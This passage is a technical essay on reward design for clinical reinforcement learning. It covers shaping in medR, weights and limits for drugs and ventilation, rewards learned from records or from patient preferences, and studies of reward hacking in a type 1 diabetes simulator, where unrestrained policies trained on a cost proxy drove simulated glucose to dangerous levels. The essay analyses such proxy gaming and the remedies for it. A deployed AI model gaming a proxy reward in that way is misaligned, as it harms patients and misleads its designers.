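Weighting readings by age is a sensible answer to the sample-and-hold problem, but the sepsis code in the paper weakens it by dividing by the sum of the weights. If all readings are equally old, the weights cancel. A separate part of the potential rewards fresh data whatever the results show. A system that could order its own tests would therefore earn points for ordering them, but the policies in *medR* can't order tests.

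### How potential differences cancel

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential differences in 1999 as a way to speed up learning. *Potential-based shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to an existing reward, and their theorem says that this leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is easiest to see over three steps:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving a *telescoping* sum that equals γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀ over T steps. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the policy doesn't affect the starting state, and that γᵀΦ_T goes to zero over an endless course if the potential is bounded. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the guarantee also covers potentials that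 change with time, such as the decaying one in *medR*.

This does protect against some kinds of gaming. If a patient's potential falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and then recovers, the recovery earns a reward of about +0.59, but the fall earns −0.60, and the two steps total −0.02 after discounting. A policy therefore can't increase its total reward by letting patients deteriorate and then rescuing them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps in such a cycle can still have positive rewards, so the protection applies to the total. Holding a patient steady at 0.8 earns −0.008 per hour, so that brings no bonus either.

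*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when episodes end, the potential of the final state can change which policy is best, because different policies may end in different states. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at every ending.

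### What remains of the reward in *medR*

All of this assumes that there is a main reward underneath, which already describes what the designer wants. *medR* has no such reward, because its design deliberately leaves survival out. The paper acknowledges that it borrows only the form of shaping. Its return is therefore

γᵀΦ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0) − λ × (discounted treatment costs)

The appendix to *medR* derives the same expression, although it writes the potential without its decay over time. With the decay included, very little of the patient's final health is left. If health runs from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, the largest difference that final health can make to the return is:

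| Length of the record | Largest effect of final health |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.56 |
| 48 hours | 0.31 |
| 72 hours | 0.17 |
| One week | 0.02 |

The sepsis records run for up to 72 hours. In the example code, the lowest dose of one drug costs 0.0625 per hour, and the highest doses of both drugs together cost 0.5 per hour. Three hours on the lowest dose of one drug at the start of treatment therefore cost more than the difference between the worst and the best possible health at the end. Physiology also makes up only a third of the potential in that example, which reduces the 0.17 to about 0.06, or roughly one hour of that dose. (The code leaves one component undefined and can't run as printed, so the version that the researchers used must have differed somewhat.)

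Taken literally, this reward would often favour giving no treatment. Summed over an infinite time, the potential differences come to −Φ(s₀, 0) for every policy, so only the treatment cost is left to optimise. The proof in the appendix relies on this infinite sum, so it doesn't support the claim that the reward amounts to maximising physiological improvement while limiting treatment.

Another argument in the appendix is that the factor γᵀ rewards the policy for shortening the stay. That can work only if the policy influences when the episode ends, and the fixed window for the sepsis records limits this. Where episodes can end early, the first fault described in this section returns. A death at hour 12 with a health score of 0.25 adds 0.19 to the return, while reaching hour 72 in perfect health adds 0.17, minus the penalty for 60 more hours of treatment. Setting the potential to zero at death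 would fix that comparison, but the theorem requires it to be zero at every ending, which would leave only the treatment penalty.

The trained policies did not stop treating people, probably because the offline methods in *medR* keep a policy close to what clinicians did. The study reports that policies trained on the hand-made rewards tended to give higher doses. A reward that depends mostly on treatment cost would produce the same pattern.

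### The results for *medR*

The study tested its rewards on records from 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 receiving continuous dialysis. Its main result is that the new policies scored 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% better than clinicians on the three tasks. These figures are estimated from old records, using a reward generated by DeepSeek-R1, a language model that was not used in training. Using a separate model is fairer than scoring the policies with *medR*'s own rewards, but the scores still measure agreement with a standard of good care generated by one language model. The percentages also depend on where zero falls on that reward's scale.

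| Source of the policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival reward only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Physiology reward only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Hand-made mixture | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| *medR* with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Higher scores are better, and every trained policy beat the clinicians on this measure, including the ones that supposedly lingered. In sepsis, *medR* was less than one point ahead of the plain physiology reward, and their 95% intervals overlap. In dialysis, the gap between the mixture and *medR* is 0.9 points and both intervals are more than 30 points wide, yet the paper cites the mixture's low score as proof of lingering. The ventilation result is stronger because *medR* leads the mixture by about five points and their intervals do not overlap.

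*medR* also compared versions of its own reward with and without potential differences. For sepsis, the correlation between a patient's total reward and a score combining survival and stable organ function was 0.68 with potential differences and 0.44 without. For ventilation, it was 0.69 with and 0.41 without. This is decent evidence that improvement during a stay tracks the outcome better than a running total of good hours. It doesn't show that a policy that maximises the reward would save more patients, because the correlations come from old records.

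To discourage lingering, a designer can keep potential differences in their original role, as an aid to learning, and add them to a main reward that gives discharge and death their own values. The survival-only reward that *medR* used for comparison gives +100 for survival and −100 for death. With γ = 0.99, these happen to equal the discounted totals of +1 and −1 per hour for ever. If a heparin reward of up to +1 per hour is added, a patient who goes home well is worth at least as much as one who stays in range on the ward indefinitely, and an early death never improves the score.

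## Adding other goals: side effects, doses, several lab values and survival

A reward that gives discharge and death their own values already pursues more than one goal. Other terms can cover a drug's side effects, the burden of repeated treatment and the state of other organs. Most designs simply add the terms up:

reward = range score + w₁ × (other ranges) − w₂ × dose − w₃ × (repeated treatment) + survival bonus or death penalty

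Each weight w sets how much of one goal the policy will trade for another, even if the designer chose the value only because it made training work.

### Two drugs and one weight

Suppose a lab value is in range on 90% of days with drug A, 80% with drug B and 30% without treatment. Drug A is harder on the kidneys, so a day's dose counts as 3 units of toxicity, compared with 1 for drug B. The reward is 1 for each day in range, minus w for each unit of toxicity, so A averages 0.9 − 3w per day and B averages 0.8 − w.

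| Weight w | Drug A | Drug B | No treatment | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | A |
| 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.30 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | A and B tie |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | B |
| 0.6 | −0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | No treatment |

The choice flips from A to B at 0.05, and above 0.5 the policy stops treating people.

To choose w sensibly, the designer needs to know how toxicity and days out of range harm patients. Suppose each daily unit of toxicity adds 0.01% to the risk of kidney failure, and each day out of range adds 0.05% to the risk of a stroke. If the two harms are equally bad, w is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, and B is the better drug. If a stroke is ten times as bad as kidney failure, w is 0.02 and A is better. Trials could estimate the two risks, but the factor of ten is a value judgement, and patients may reasonably disagree about it.

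The unit of dose matters too. If drug A is more toxic than drug B but works at 5 mg a day where B needs 50 mg, a penalty per milligram makes A look better, whatever weight the penalty is given.

### Penalties on dose and on repeated treatment

A dose penalty discourages a policy from buying a slightly better lab value with a lot of extra drug. (The hourly treatment cost in *medR* is a penalty of this kind.) Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, combined one with a *zone reward* for glucose:

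- +10 for glucose between 100 and 150 mg/dL
- −1 for glucose below 100 that is not rising, or above 150 and still rising
- −100 for glucose below 70 or above 200, which ends the episode
- −0.1 × dose², for doses of 0 to 5 units of insulin

The penalty for moving in the wrong direction helps because a plain range ignores whether glucose is rising or falling. Insulin takes time to act, so a patient at 190 whose glucose is already falling may need no more of it. However, the rule as printed subtracts a point at every step for a steady 90, which is healthy, but nothing for a steady 190.

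Basu and colleagues wanted as little insulin as possible because they were concerned about patients becoming resistant to it. However, the penalty squares each dose, so it mostly discourages large single doses rather than total insulin use. It subtracts 2.5 points for one dose of 5 units, but only 0.5 in total for five doses of 1 unit.

Basu and colleagues trained several policies with this reward on one simulated adult. A policy that remembered its last 15 actions used doses of up to 5 units and often overdosed after meals, which ended the run with low glucose. A policy that received an estimate of the insulin still active in the body gave only the smallest dose, and none of its ten test runs ended in low glucose. Both policies had the same reward, so the dose penalty can't have prevented the overdoses. The researchers say they observed the second policy's caution but couldn't guarantee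 it without constraints.

A penalty for repeated treatment addresses the same delay more directly. If glucose is still high an hour after an injection, a policy may recommend another before the first has taken full effect. *GUIDE*, which can recommend a snack, an insulin injection or nothing each hour, includes a repetition term along with terms for meals, insulin, sleep and stability. The bounds on these extra terms take the form

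clip(α × f, lower limit, upper limit)

where f measures something such as the time since the last meal and α sets its strength. Without an upper limit, a rule that paid for time since the last injection would pay more every hour, and a policy could profit by never recommending insulin again. A limit of 50 points would hold that gain to 1,200 points a day, the same as a single hour of perfect glucose.

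The glucose term is meant to dominate the reward in *GUIDE*, so the limits need to be small compared with it. It is unclear whether they are, because the paper's list of parameters gives the strengths of the rules but not the limits. An hour at 60 mg/dL subtracts 840 points, but the repetition rule has a strength of 1,000 and some insulin rules go up to 2,000. If a repeated recommendation subtracts the full 1,000, the policy might leave a patient at 60 mg/dL for an hour to avoid suggesting a second snack.

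In simulations of 25 people, the best *GUIDE* policy kept glucose in range 85.5% of the time, with about 0.5% of the time below range. With random recommendations, the figures were 61.8% and 5.9%. These results assume that people follow every recommendation exactly, which is optimistic for a system whose extra terms are mostly about human behaviour.

### Several ranges at once

A reward for ventilation needs more than one target range because settings that improve one measurement can worsen another. Higher pressure may raise blood oxygen but injure the lungs, while gentler breaths may let carbon dioxide build up and make the blood acidic. Yousuf and colleagues score seven measurements each hour, adding a measurement's full weight if it is in range and nothing if it isn't. They divide the total by 12 so that an hour with every measurement in range scores 1.

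| Measurement | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.3–7.45 | 2 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | 55–80 mmHg | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, blood sample | 88–96% | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, fingertip | 88–96% | 2 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood | 28–55 mmHg | 2 |
| Mean arterial blood pressure | 60–109 mmHg | 1 |
| Heart rate | 70–109 per minute | 1 |

Three of the seven rows measure oxygen, so oxygen accounts for half the score even though no single weight is above 2. Because the score is a sum, good values can also offset a dangerous one. A patient in shock with a mean pressure of 45 mmHg and everything else in range scores 0.92, the same as a patient whose only value outside the target range is a normal resting heart rate of 65.

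A designer could score each hour by its worst measurement, which would rule out such trades. But then improving any other measurement would earn nothing, and one faulty sensor could wipe out the whole score. A better compromise is probably to let the penalty for each measurement grow with its distance from the range.

Teams also choose conflicting ranges. The ventilation reward in *medDreamer* adds points for a saturation of 94–98% and a mean pressure of 70–80 mmHg, and subtracts half as many for readings outside those ranges. It therefore penalizes a saturation of 92%, which is within the target range used by Yousuf and colleagues.

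Other recent designs base the reward on different measures. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its step-by-step rewards from driving pressure, which relates to lung injury, and the Apache-II score, a measure of how ill the patient is. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) rewards changes in oxygen saturation and penalises aggressive settings. It chose the weights by cross-validation, which means trying several values on different parts of the training data. Like choosing weights by hand, this requires a value judgement, because someone has to choose the score used to pick the best weights.

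### Paying for time off the ventilator

Yousuf and colleagues also subtract 1 every hour, which equals the maximum hourly reward from the seven ranges. This removes the incentive to prolong treatment but, on its own, would bring back the incentive to end it early, so they add a bonus for *ventilator-free days*. These are the days left, usually out of the first 28 or 30, after a patient comes off the ventilator. The count stops if the patient dies or needs the ventilator again, and a patient who dies on the ventilator gets zero.

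They give this bonus at every hour of ventilation, so on its own it can favour longer stays, although they argue that it can't because it shrinks to zero as the stay approaches the limit. With a 28-day limit, a patient ventilated for two days receives 26/28 of the full bonus for 48 hours, and one ventilated for a week receives 21/28 of it for 168 hours. With γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are about 35 and 61 times the bonus's weight. The hourly penalty counteracts this, and in their data it seems to have been strong enough, since records with longer stays had lower estimated values (a correlation of −0.33).

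### When survival drowns out the rest

Yousuf and colleagues also tried adding a survival reward of +100 or −100 at the end of ventilation to the range-based reward. The correlation between the estimated value of a patient's record and its range score was then only 0.04, compared with 0.37 when they used ventilator-free days instead.

The sizes of the terms explain why. Over an average record of about 100 hours, raising the range score from 0.6 to 0.8 adds about 13 points to the discounted return. Surviving instead of dying adds about 73, nearly six times as much.

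The test checks whether the range terms influence the learned values. It doesn't prove that ventilator-free days make a better reward, since a designer who cares only about survival might be happy for survival to dominate. But it is an easy way to find out whether a term that took months of discussion with clinicians has any effect.

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* describes SepsisAgent, a language model that recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis every four hours. Its reward function is meant to keep the other terms small but noticeable.

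| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Survival | +15 |
| Death | −15 |
| Organ-failure score (SOFA, 0 to 24) rises by 1 | −0.125 |
| Organ-failure score stays the same, above zero | −0.025 |
| Lactate rises by 1 mmol/L | −1.52 |
| Lactate rises by 6 mmol/L | −2.00 |
| Breach of sepsis guidelines | −10 |

The lactate term is −2 × tanh(change), which levels off so that one large change can't outweigh the reward for survival. A 1 mmol/L rise in lactate lowers the reward as much as a 12-point rise in the organ failure score, a ratio that few clinicians would choose.

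However, this levelling off lets a policy gain points when lactate rises quickly and then falls slowly. If lactate jumps by 6 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next six, the policy loses 2.0 points for the jump and gains 9.1 for the recovery. It ends about 7 points ahead, though lactate is back where it started. If the reward used the plain change in lactate, the rise and the fall would cancel. A policy could hardly produce this pattern on purpose in a real patient, but it could come close by delaying treatment and then rescuing the patient.

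A final cap limits the damage by holding the sum of all terms between −20 and +20, so a survivor can gain at most 5 points from everything else. But the cap also halves the penalty for a guideline breach when the patient dies, because death and a breach together would total −25, which the cap raises to −20.

The guideline penalty is also stricter than it looks. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so, ignoring the cap, a breach with a 10-point penalty increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of survival by more than about 33 percentage points. That is sensible where strong evidence supports the guideline, but much less so for an unusual patient whom the guideline doesn't fit.

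Even SepsisAgent's survival term is partly a proxy. The agent was trained on simulated patients, so its survival reward presumably came from the simulator's prediction of death within 90 days. In about 80% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the predicted risk is higher for the patient who died.

The same study does give a good reason to look beyond the next reading. It tested three general-purpose language models that could see predicted responses to each treatment but lacked SepsisAgent's training. Emergency-medicine experts checked a sample of 241 episodes and found that these models overdosed patients in 7% to 10% of them, mainly in trying to restore blood pressure quickly.

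### Limits in place of weights

A designer can set a limit on harm without giving it a weight. In a *constrained* problem, the policy maximises its return R while keeping a separate total C, such as toxicity, at or below a limit d:

maximise R(policy) subject to C(policy) ≤ d

A common way to solve this is to subtract λ × (C − d) from the return and keep raising λ while the policy's C exceeds the limit d, so the algorithm finds the weight itself. Clinicians can also discuss a limit such as "no more than 1% of the time below 70 mg/dL" more easily than a weight such as "w = 0.05".

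But C is usually an average over patients, so a policy can meet the limit while some patients exceed it. Suppose the designer in the two-drug example limits average toxicity to 2. Giving everyone drug B meets the limit and keeps patients in range on 80% of days. Giving half of them drug A instead also meets the limit and raises the figure to 85%. The policy would therefore choose the second option, which exposes half the patients to a toxicity of 3. If no patient should exceed 2, the designer has to apply the limit to each patient.

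Limits on actions are more dependable than limits on results. An insulin pump can block any dose above a maximum, whatever the policy has learned. Keeping glucose above 70 mg/dL requires a forecast, which an offline system makes from old records. Some patients are too ill to meet every limit at once, so the designer still has to decide which one to relax.

In *VentAgent*, Hao, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue against scoring ventilation with a single weighted sum, because fixed weights hide safety limits and can't adapt when, for example, a patient should give up some oxygen to avoid a lung rupture. They keep separate scores for oxygen, acid balance and lung protection. Language models generate arguments for each goal, and another model then makes the decision. Some of the rules put goals in order, such as one that rewards carbon dioxide control only once blood pH is above a safe threshold,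 so a policy can't trade a dangerous pH for a good carbon dioxide reading.

This is a sensible way to write down priorities, but it still relies on weights. Each of the three scores is a weighted sum, and the final trade-off now depends on a language model's judgement, which is harder to check than a number. Rules can also have the wrong effect. The lung-protection score is set to −1 when blood pressure is too low and the ventilator's background pressure is too high. Otherwise, the score has no lower limit, so as written, a patient whose lung pressures had already pushed it below −1 would score better after their blood pressure collapsed.

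### Learning the reward from clinicians' records

*Inverse reinforcement learning* avoids hand-set weights by working backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, applied this to heparin, using the records of 1,911 intensive-care patients. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A policy treats simulated patients, using a model of how patients respond that the researchers fitted to the records.
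2. A neural network adjusts its reward so that the clinicians' recorded treatment scores higher than the policy's.
3. The policy improves itself under the new reward, and the cycle starts again.

Clinicians consider factors that the aPTT leaves out, such as other illnesses and drugs. A learned reward might capture some of these factors without anyone having to list them.

Lim and Lee scored their policy on the usual aPTT reward. In simulated patients, it earned about 5 points, compared with about 4 for a similar method trained directly on that reward. On the real test records, the estimated differences between methods were small. They also reported a higher success rate than clinicians, with success defined as at least two hours well within range. But they counted the clinicians' successes in real records and the policy's in 36-hour simulations, so the comparison is weak evidence that the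 policy doses better.

The main objection is that a learned reward copies past practice, including its mistakes. If doctors on a ward routinely gave heavier patients too little heparin, the network would learn to reward those low doses. Lim and Lee think it is reasonable to treat the records as near-expert treatment. Nemati and colleagues instead built their heparin policy on the assumption that the clinical examples were suboptimal and an algorithm could improve on them. Hao and colleagues add that records show what clinicians did but rarely why, so a model may link aggressive ventilation with death just because the sickest patients receive it.

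Behaviour also doesn't determine a unique reward. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any treatment, so the method needs extra assumptions to choose among the possible rewards. And the network can learn only from its inputs. Lim and Lee left the aPTT out of the patient's state, so their learned reward can't directly depend on the test that clinicians use to adjust the dose.

A learned reward is probably most useful as a check on a hand-written one. When the two disagree about a patient, it is worth finding out whether the clinicians were wrong or the designer forgot something.

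### Asking patients what they want

The value judgement in the two-drug example belongs to the patient, but records show what clinicians did. Emerson and colleagues designed a system called PAINT to let people with type 1 diabetes express such judgements. The patient draws a line beneath a chart of past glucose readings, high where they were happy with how things went and low where they weren't. A neural network learns a reward from the drawing and applies it to the rest of the patient's records.

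A separate policy, trained on the Magni risk function, keeps the result safe. The final policy maximises

λ × (value under the patient's reward) − (its dose − the safe policy's dose)²

and the patient sets λ with a slider. At a low setting the doses stay close to the safe policy's, and at a higher one the patient's wishes count for more.

Emerson and colleagues tested PAINT in simulation, using formulas in place of the drawings. As little as two days of labelled data shifted the results in the intended direction. In one test, the formula favoured more insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in range after meals rose from 33% to 44%, but the policy gave the extra insulin after meals instead of before. Emerson and colleagues suggest that pre-meal doses varied too little in the records for the policy to learn from them.

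The system's performance also held up when the researchers reversed 80% of the labels. That is reassuring about safety, but it also suggests that the labels had limited influence, since reversing them should have worsened the performance of a system that followed them. The goals in that test, such as more time in range, were close to what the original controller already aimed for. The system might be harder to adapt to a patient with a less common goal.

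Another of their tests shows why the safe policy matters. Lying on a glucose sensor can produce a false low reading, which makes controllers wrongly cut insulin. The formula corrected for this by rewarding higher doses whenever the reading changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes. But a real fall in glucose can look identical, and extra insulin would then be dangerous. A patient would know about having slept on the sensor, but the reward learned from that patient's drawing might not distinguish a false low from a real one.

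Preferences suit choices where patients differ and the stakes are moderate, such as accepting slightly higher glucose in return for fewer lows at work. Researchers have also used them to repair a faulty glucose reward. They are a poor guide to harms that patients can't see in their own charts, such as slow kidney damage. For those harms, the designer still needs a limit or a weight based on trials.

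## What strong optimisation does to a glucose reward

Weights, limits and patients' preferences can bring a reward closer to what patients need, but some mismatch will remain. Designers therefore need to know what happens when a capable algorithm trains for a long time on a somewhat wrong reward. Insulin dosing has become a standard test bed for this question because a good simulator of type 1 diabetes exists, and policies can fail in it without hurting anyone. In each experiment, the researchers chose one reward as the proxy and another as the true reward.

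### Lower risk at a higher price

The simulator, which Fox and colleagues also used, extends a type 1 diabetes model approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a glucose sensor with noisy readings. Every five minutes, the policy receives the readings and insulin doses from the last four hours, then chooses the next dose.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used a glycaemic risk score as the proxy reward and the expected cost of treatment to the patient, including insulin and hospital visits, as the true reward. They trained policies with neural networks of very different sizes, because a larger network can represent more policies and so can usually optimise harder. The larger networks reduced the risk of low glucose but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall at $1,350 for an emergency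 visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin.

At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as 4,200 units of insulin, or about three months' supply for someone who takes 45 units a day. A policy that gives five extra units a day adds about $580 a year, so it saves money only if it prevents at least one visit every 2.3 years.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the patient wants. Pan and colleagues argue that a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest plan to the safest one, and some Americans do ration insulin because of its price. For that patient, the larger network's treatment fits the definition. A patient who pays a flat monthly charge for insulin gets lower risk at no extra cost, so the same policy is simply better. Most clinicians would probably say the same. (The summary table in the paper even lists the objective as minimising health risk.)

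The experiment is better evidence of a missing term than of a system exploiting a flaw. The risk score did not include money, which a designer could add as a weighted term, as with toxicity or dose. More generally, stronger optimisation made the omission matter more. In some of the other simulations, such as highway traffic, behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size, but the glucose policies showed no such jump. True reward also fell in simulations where the two rewards were clearly positively correlated, so a designer can't rely on a good correlation in early tests.

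### Turning the roles around

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) swapped the two rewards, using cost as the proxy and the Magni score described earlier, a standard measure of health risk, as the true reward. This version is much harder to dismiss as a difference of taste, since few people would accept very dangerous glucose levels to save on insulin.

Training started from a *base policy* that imitated a conventional controller, which sets the dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Training then ran for 50 million five-minute steps, or about 475 years of simulated treatment. The researchers tuned the training settings so that hacking would occur when nothing restrained the policy. The experiment therefore shows how bad hacking can get and which remedies work, but not how often hacking would happen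 by accident.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher (less negative) is better. For methods with an adjustable strength, the table shows the result at the best setting.

| Training | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −72.6 |
| Cost only, no restraint | −599.0 |
| Cost, with doses kept similar to the base policy's | −73.4 |
| Cost, with visited states and doses kept similar | −47.6 |
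| Risk score itself | −43.4 |

Without restraint, training raised the patient's risk to about eight times its previous level. A course in this simulator lasts 5,760 steps, or 20 days. If the totals are plain sums over those steps, the unrestrained policy averaged a risk of 104 per step, equivalent to a constant glucose of about 590 mg/dL. A real person with type 1 diabetes at that level would be in danger of ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood because the body has too little insulin.

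The proxy was also a poor measure of cost. Pan and colleagues based their price for a hospital visit on episodes of low glucose. If the proxy counted only the cost of those episodes, a policy could lower the measured cost by withholding insulin, because the hospital admission that would follow would not be counted.

Keeping doses similar to the base policy's prevented the disaster but brought no improvement. Keeping the visited states similar as well achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the risk score itself, even though the policy never received that score during training. However, the researchers picked the best constraint strength by looking at the true reward, which a real designer can't do.

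### Why similar doses can produce very different glucose

A common way to restrain a policy is to penalise it for choosing different actions from the base policy in the same state, but the effects of small differences in dose can accumulate. Suppose a patient needs 1 unit of insulin an hour between meals, and the new policy always gives 5% less than the base policy. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, glucose starts to rise by 2.5 mg/dL an hour. It keeps rising until the base policy's own response to high glucose makes up the missing 5%. If that response is weak, say 1% more insulin for each 20 mg/dL, glucose settles about 105 mg/dL higher after several days.

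Yet if the base policy's doses normally vary by 20%, a 5% cut is well within the usual variation. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of action probabilities, is only about 0.03 per step. The penalty uses an average over steps, so it stays at 0.03 however far glucose drifts.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. For any penalty in a very broad family of measures of action similarity, they could construct a case where a policy improves its penalised score while its true reward falls below the base policy's. Their proof uses an example in which nearly everyone starts in a good state and can slip permanently into a bad one. The chance of slipping at each step is 1% under the base policy and 2% under the new policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, this difference of one percentage point in the actions reduces the discounted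 share of time in the good state from a half to a third.

The same weakness probably affects offline systems that allow only doses a clinician might plausibly have given, because that limit restrains each dose separately. A policy that always picks the lowest plausible dose could obey the limit at every step and still take the patient somewhere no clinician would have. (Laidlaw and colleagues did not test offline methods.)

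### The guarantee for similar states

The remedy is to compare where the two policies spend their time. The *occupancy measure* μ of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. A measure called the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², compares two of them:

χ² = average of (μ_new / μ_base − 1), over the states and actions that the new policy visits

If the two policies spend the same share of their time in each state, χ² is 0. If the new policy spends all its time in states where the base policy spent half of its time, and in the same proportions, the ratio there is 2 and χ² is 1.

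The theorem concerns a proxy that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. The new policy must not go anywhere the base policy never goes. Then

(true gain) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain) / σ′ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the new policy's average reward minus the base policy's, with later rewards discounted. The standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy are σ and σ′. The true reward is guaranteed to improve if the proxy reward improves by more than a threshold, which rises as the new policy moves further from the base policy and is lower when the correlation between the two rewards is stronger.

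With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and χ² = 1, the deduction from the proxy gain is 0.6, so the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the deduction is 1.2 and the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise, though it may still do so.

To prove the theorem, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call the true reward Z and the proxy Z′. The difference Z′ − rZ has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to a new one can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The average of Z′ − rZ under the new policy is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the result.

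Nobody can compute χ² exactly, even for a simulated patient, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second neural network to tell the two policies' states and doses apart. When the network can do this easily, the new policy has moved far from the base policy, and the method subtracts more from its reward. A designer applying the theorem also can't know the correlation r without some measurement of the true reward. In some cases, no policy can bring the guarantee above zero even though a better policy exists.

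### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Restraint works only if the base policy is reasonably good. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried to correct the reward instead. They kept cost as the proxy and added a learned correction to it. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Pair its courses of treatment with courses from a base policy.
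3. Ask which course in each pair is better.
4. Adjust the correction to fit the answers.

The method also limits what the correction may change. Where the original proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the correction is kept close to zero. Where the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method is biased towards lowering the score of the worse course rather than raising the score of the better one. This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly. The cost proxy doesn't quite fit that description, because it also penalises good treatment for being expensive.

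The method still worked on glucose. After two rounds, its policies substantially outperformed those from every competing method, including learning a reward from scratch and restraining the policy as Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. The restraint method was at a disadvantage here because the base policy had learned from only a few demonstrations.

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired glucose reward for longer than they had during the repair, true performance eventually got worse. The traffic and pandemic simulations showed no such decline. The repair had apparently removed only the flaws that appeared in shorter training, and longer training exposed others. A designer who repairs a reward this way should therefore consider it tested only for the amount of training used during the repair.

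The comparisons also came from a formula, not from people. A simulated judge compared the total risk scores of two 20-day courses, with some random error. A clinician faced with two charts of 5,760 readings would probably rely on summaries such as time in range, so the clinician's choices would share the weaknesses of those summaries. No clinician could tell from a glucose chart whether a patient had slept badly or gained weight.

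### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, started from the fact that many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable of them. On the standardised scale, with g for the proxy gain, the policy maximises

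r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

This closely resembles the penalty used by Laidlaw and colleagues. The main difference is that it subtracts g² from χ², which reduces the penalty for the part of the policy's movement that the proxy accounts for.

| Policy | True reward, in thousands | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −79.7 | 0 |
| Method of Laidlaw and colleagues | −49.7 | −27.5 |
| Same method, comparison network trained for longer | −48.3 | −8.8 |
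| Worst-case method | −48.2 | −1.7 |

The new method's risk score is no better than the older method's when the older method's comparison network is well trained. The clear gain is in the worst case. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from training the comparison network properly, which raised the computing time from about 7 hours to 37.

The base policy scores 0 on the worst-case scale, so −1.7 means that even the robust policy could be worse than the base policy under some reward that fits the assumptions. Liu and colleagues also assumed a correlation of 0.9 in this test, which rules out many rewards under which the policy would do badly. They checked whether any glucose policy reached states that the base policy had never visited and found none that did, but they caution that the network may just be bad at recognising rare events, which in medicine could be the ones that matter most.

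### What plays the part of the truth

The three later studies treat the risk score as the true objective. They show that a designer can stop a cost proxy from ruining the risk score, but they can't show whether optimising the risk score would produce a bad policy. Pan and colleagues used the risk score as a proxy, but they compared it only with monetary cost. None of the four studies compared it with patient outcomes such as seizures, car crashes or eye damage.

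This limits how far the results apply to target-range rewards. The −43.4 for training on the risk score is the best score that training found, which may not be the best achievable. Laidlaw and colleagues were more cautious in their chatbot experiment, where they did not train on the "true" reward because they had found that a policy could hack it too.

Other research partly supports the measurements behind the score. Kovatchev and colleagues (1998) followed 96 adults with type 1 diabetes and found that the low-glucose half of their risk score, together with past episodes, explained about 40% of the variation in severe low blood sugar over the next six months. Beck and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the DCCT, the trial that established intensive insulin treatment, and found that each 10-percentage-point drop in time in range was associated with a 64% higher rate of worsening eye disease and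 a 40% higher rate of early kidney damage.

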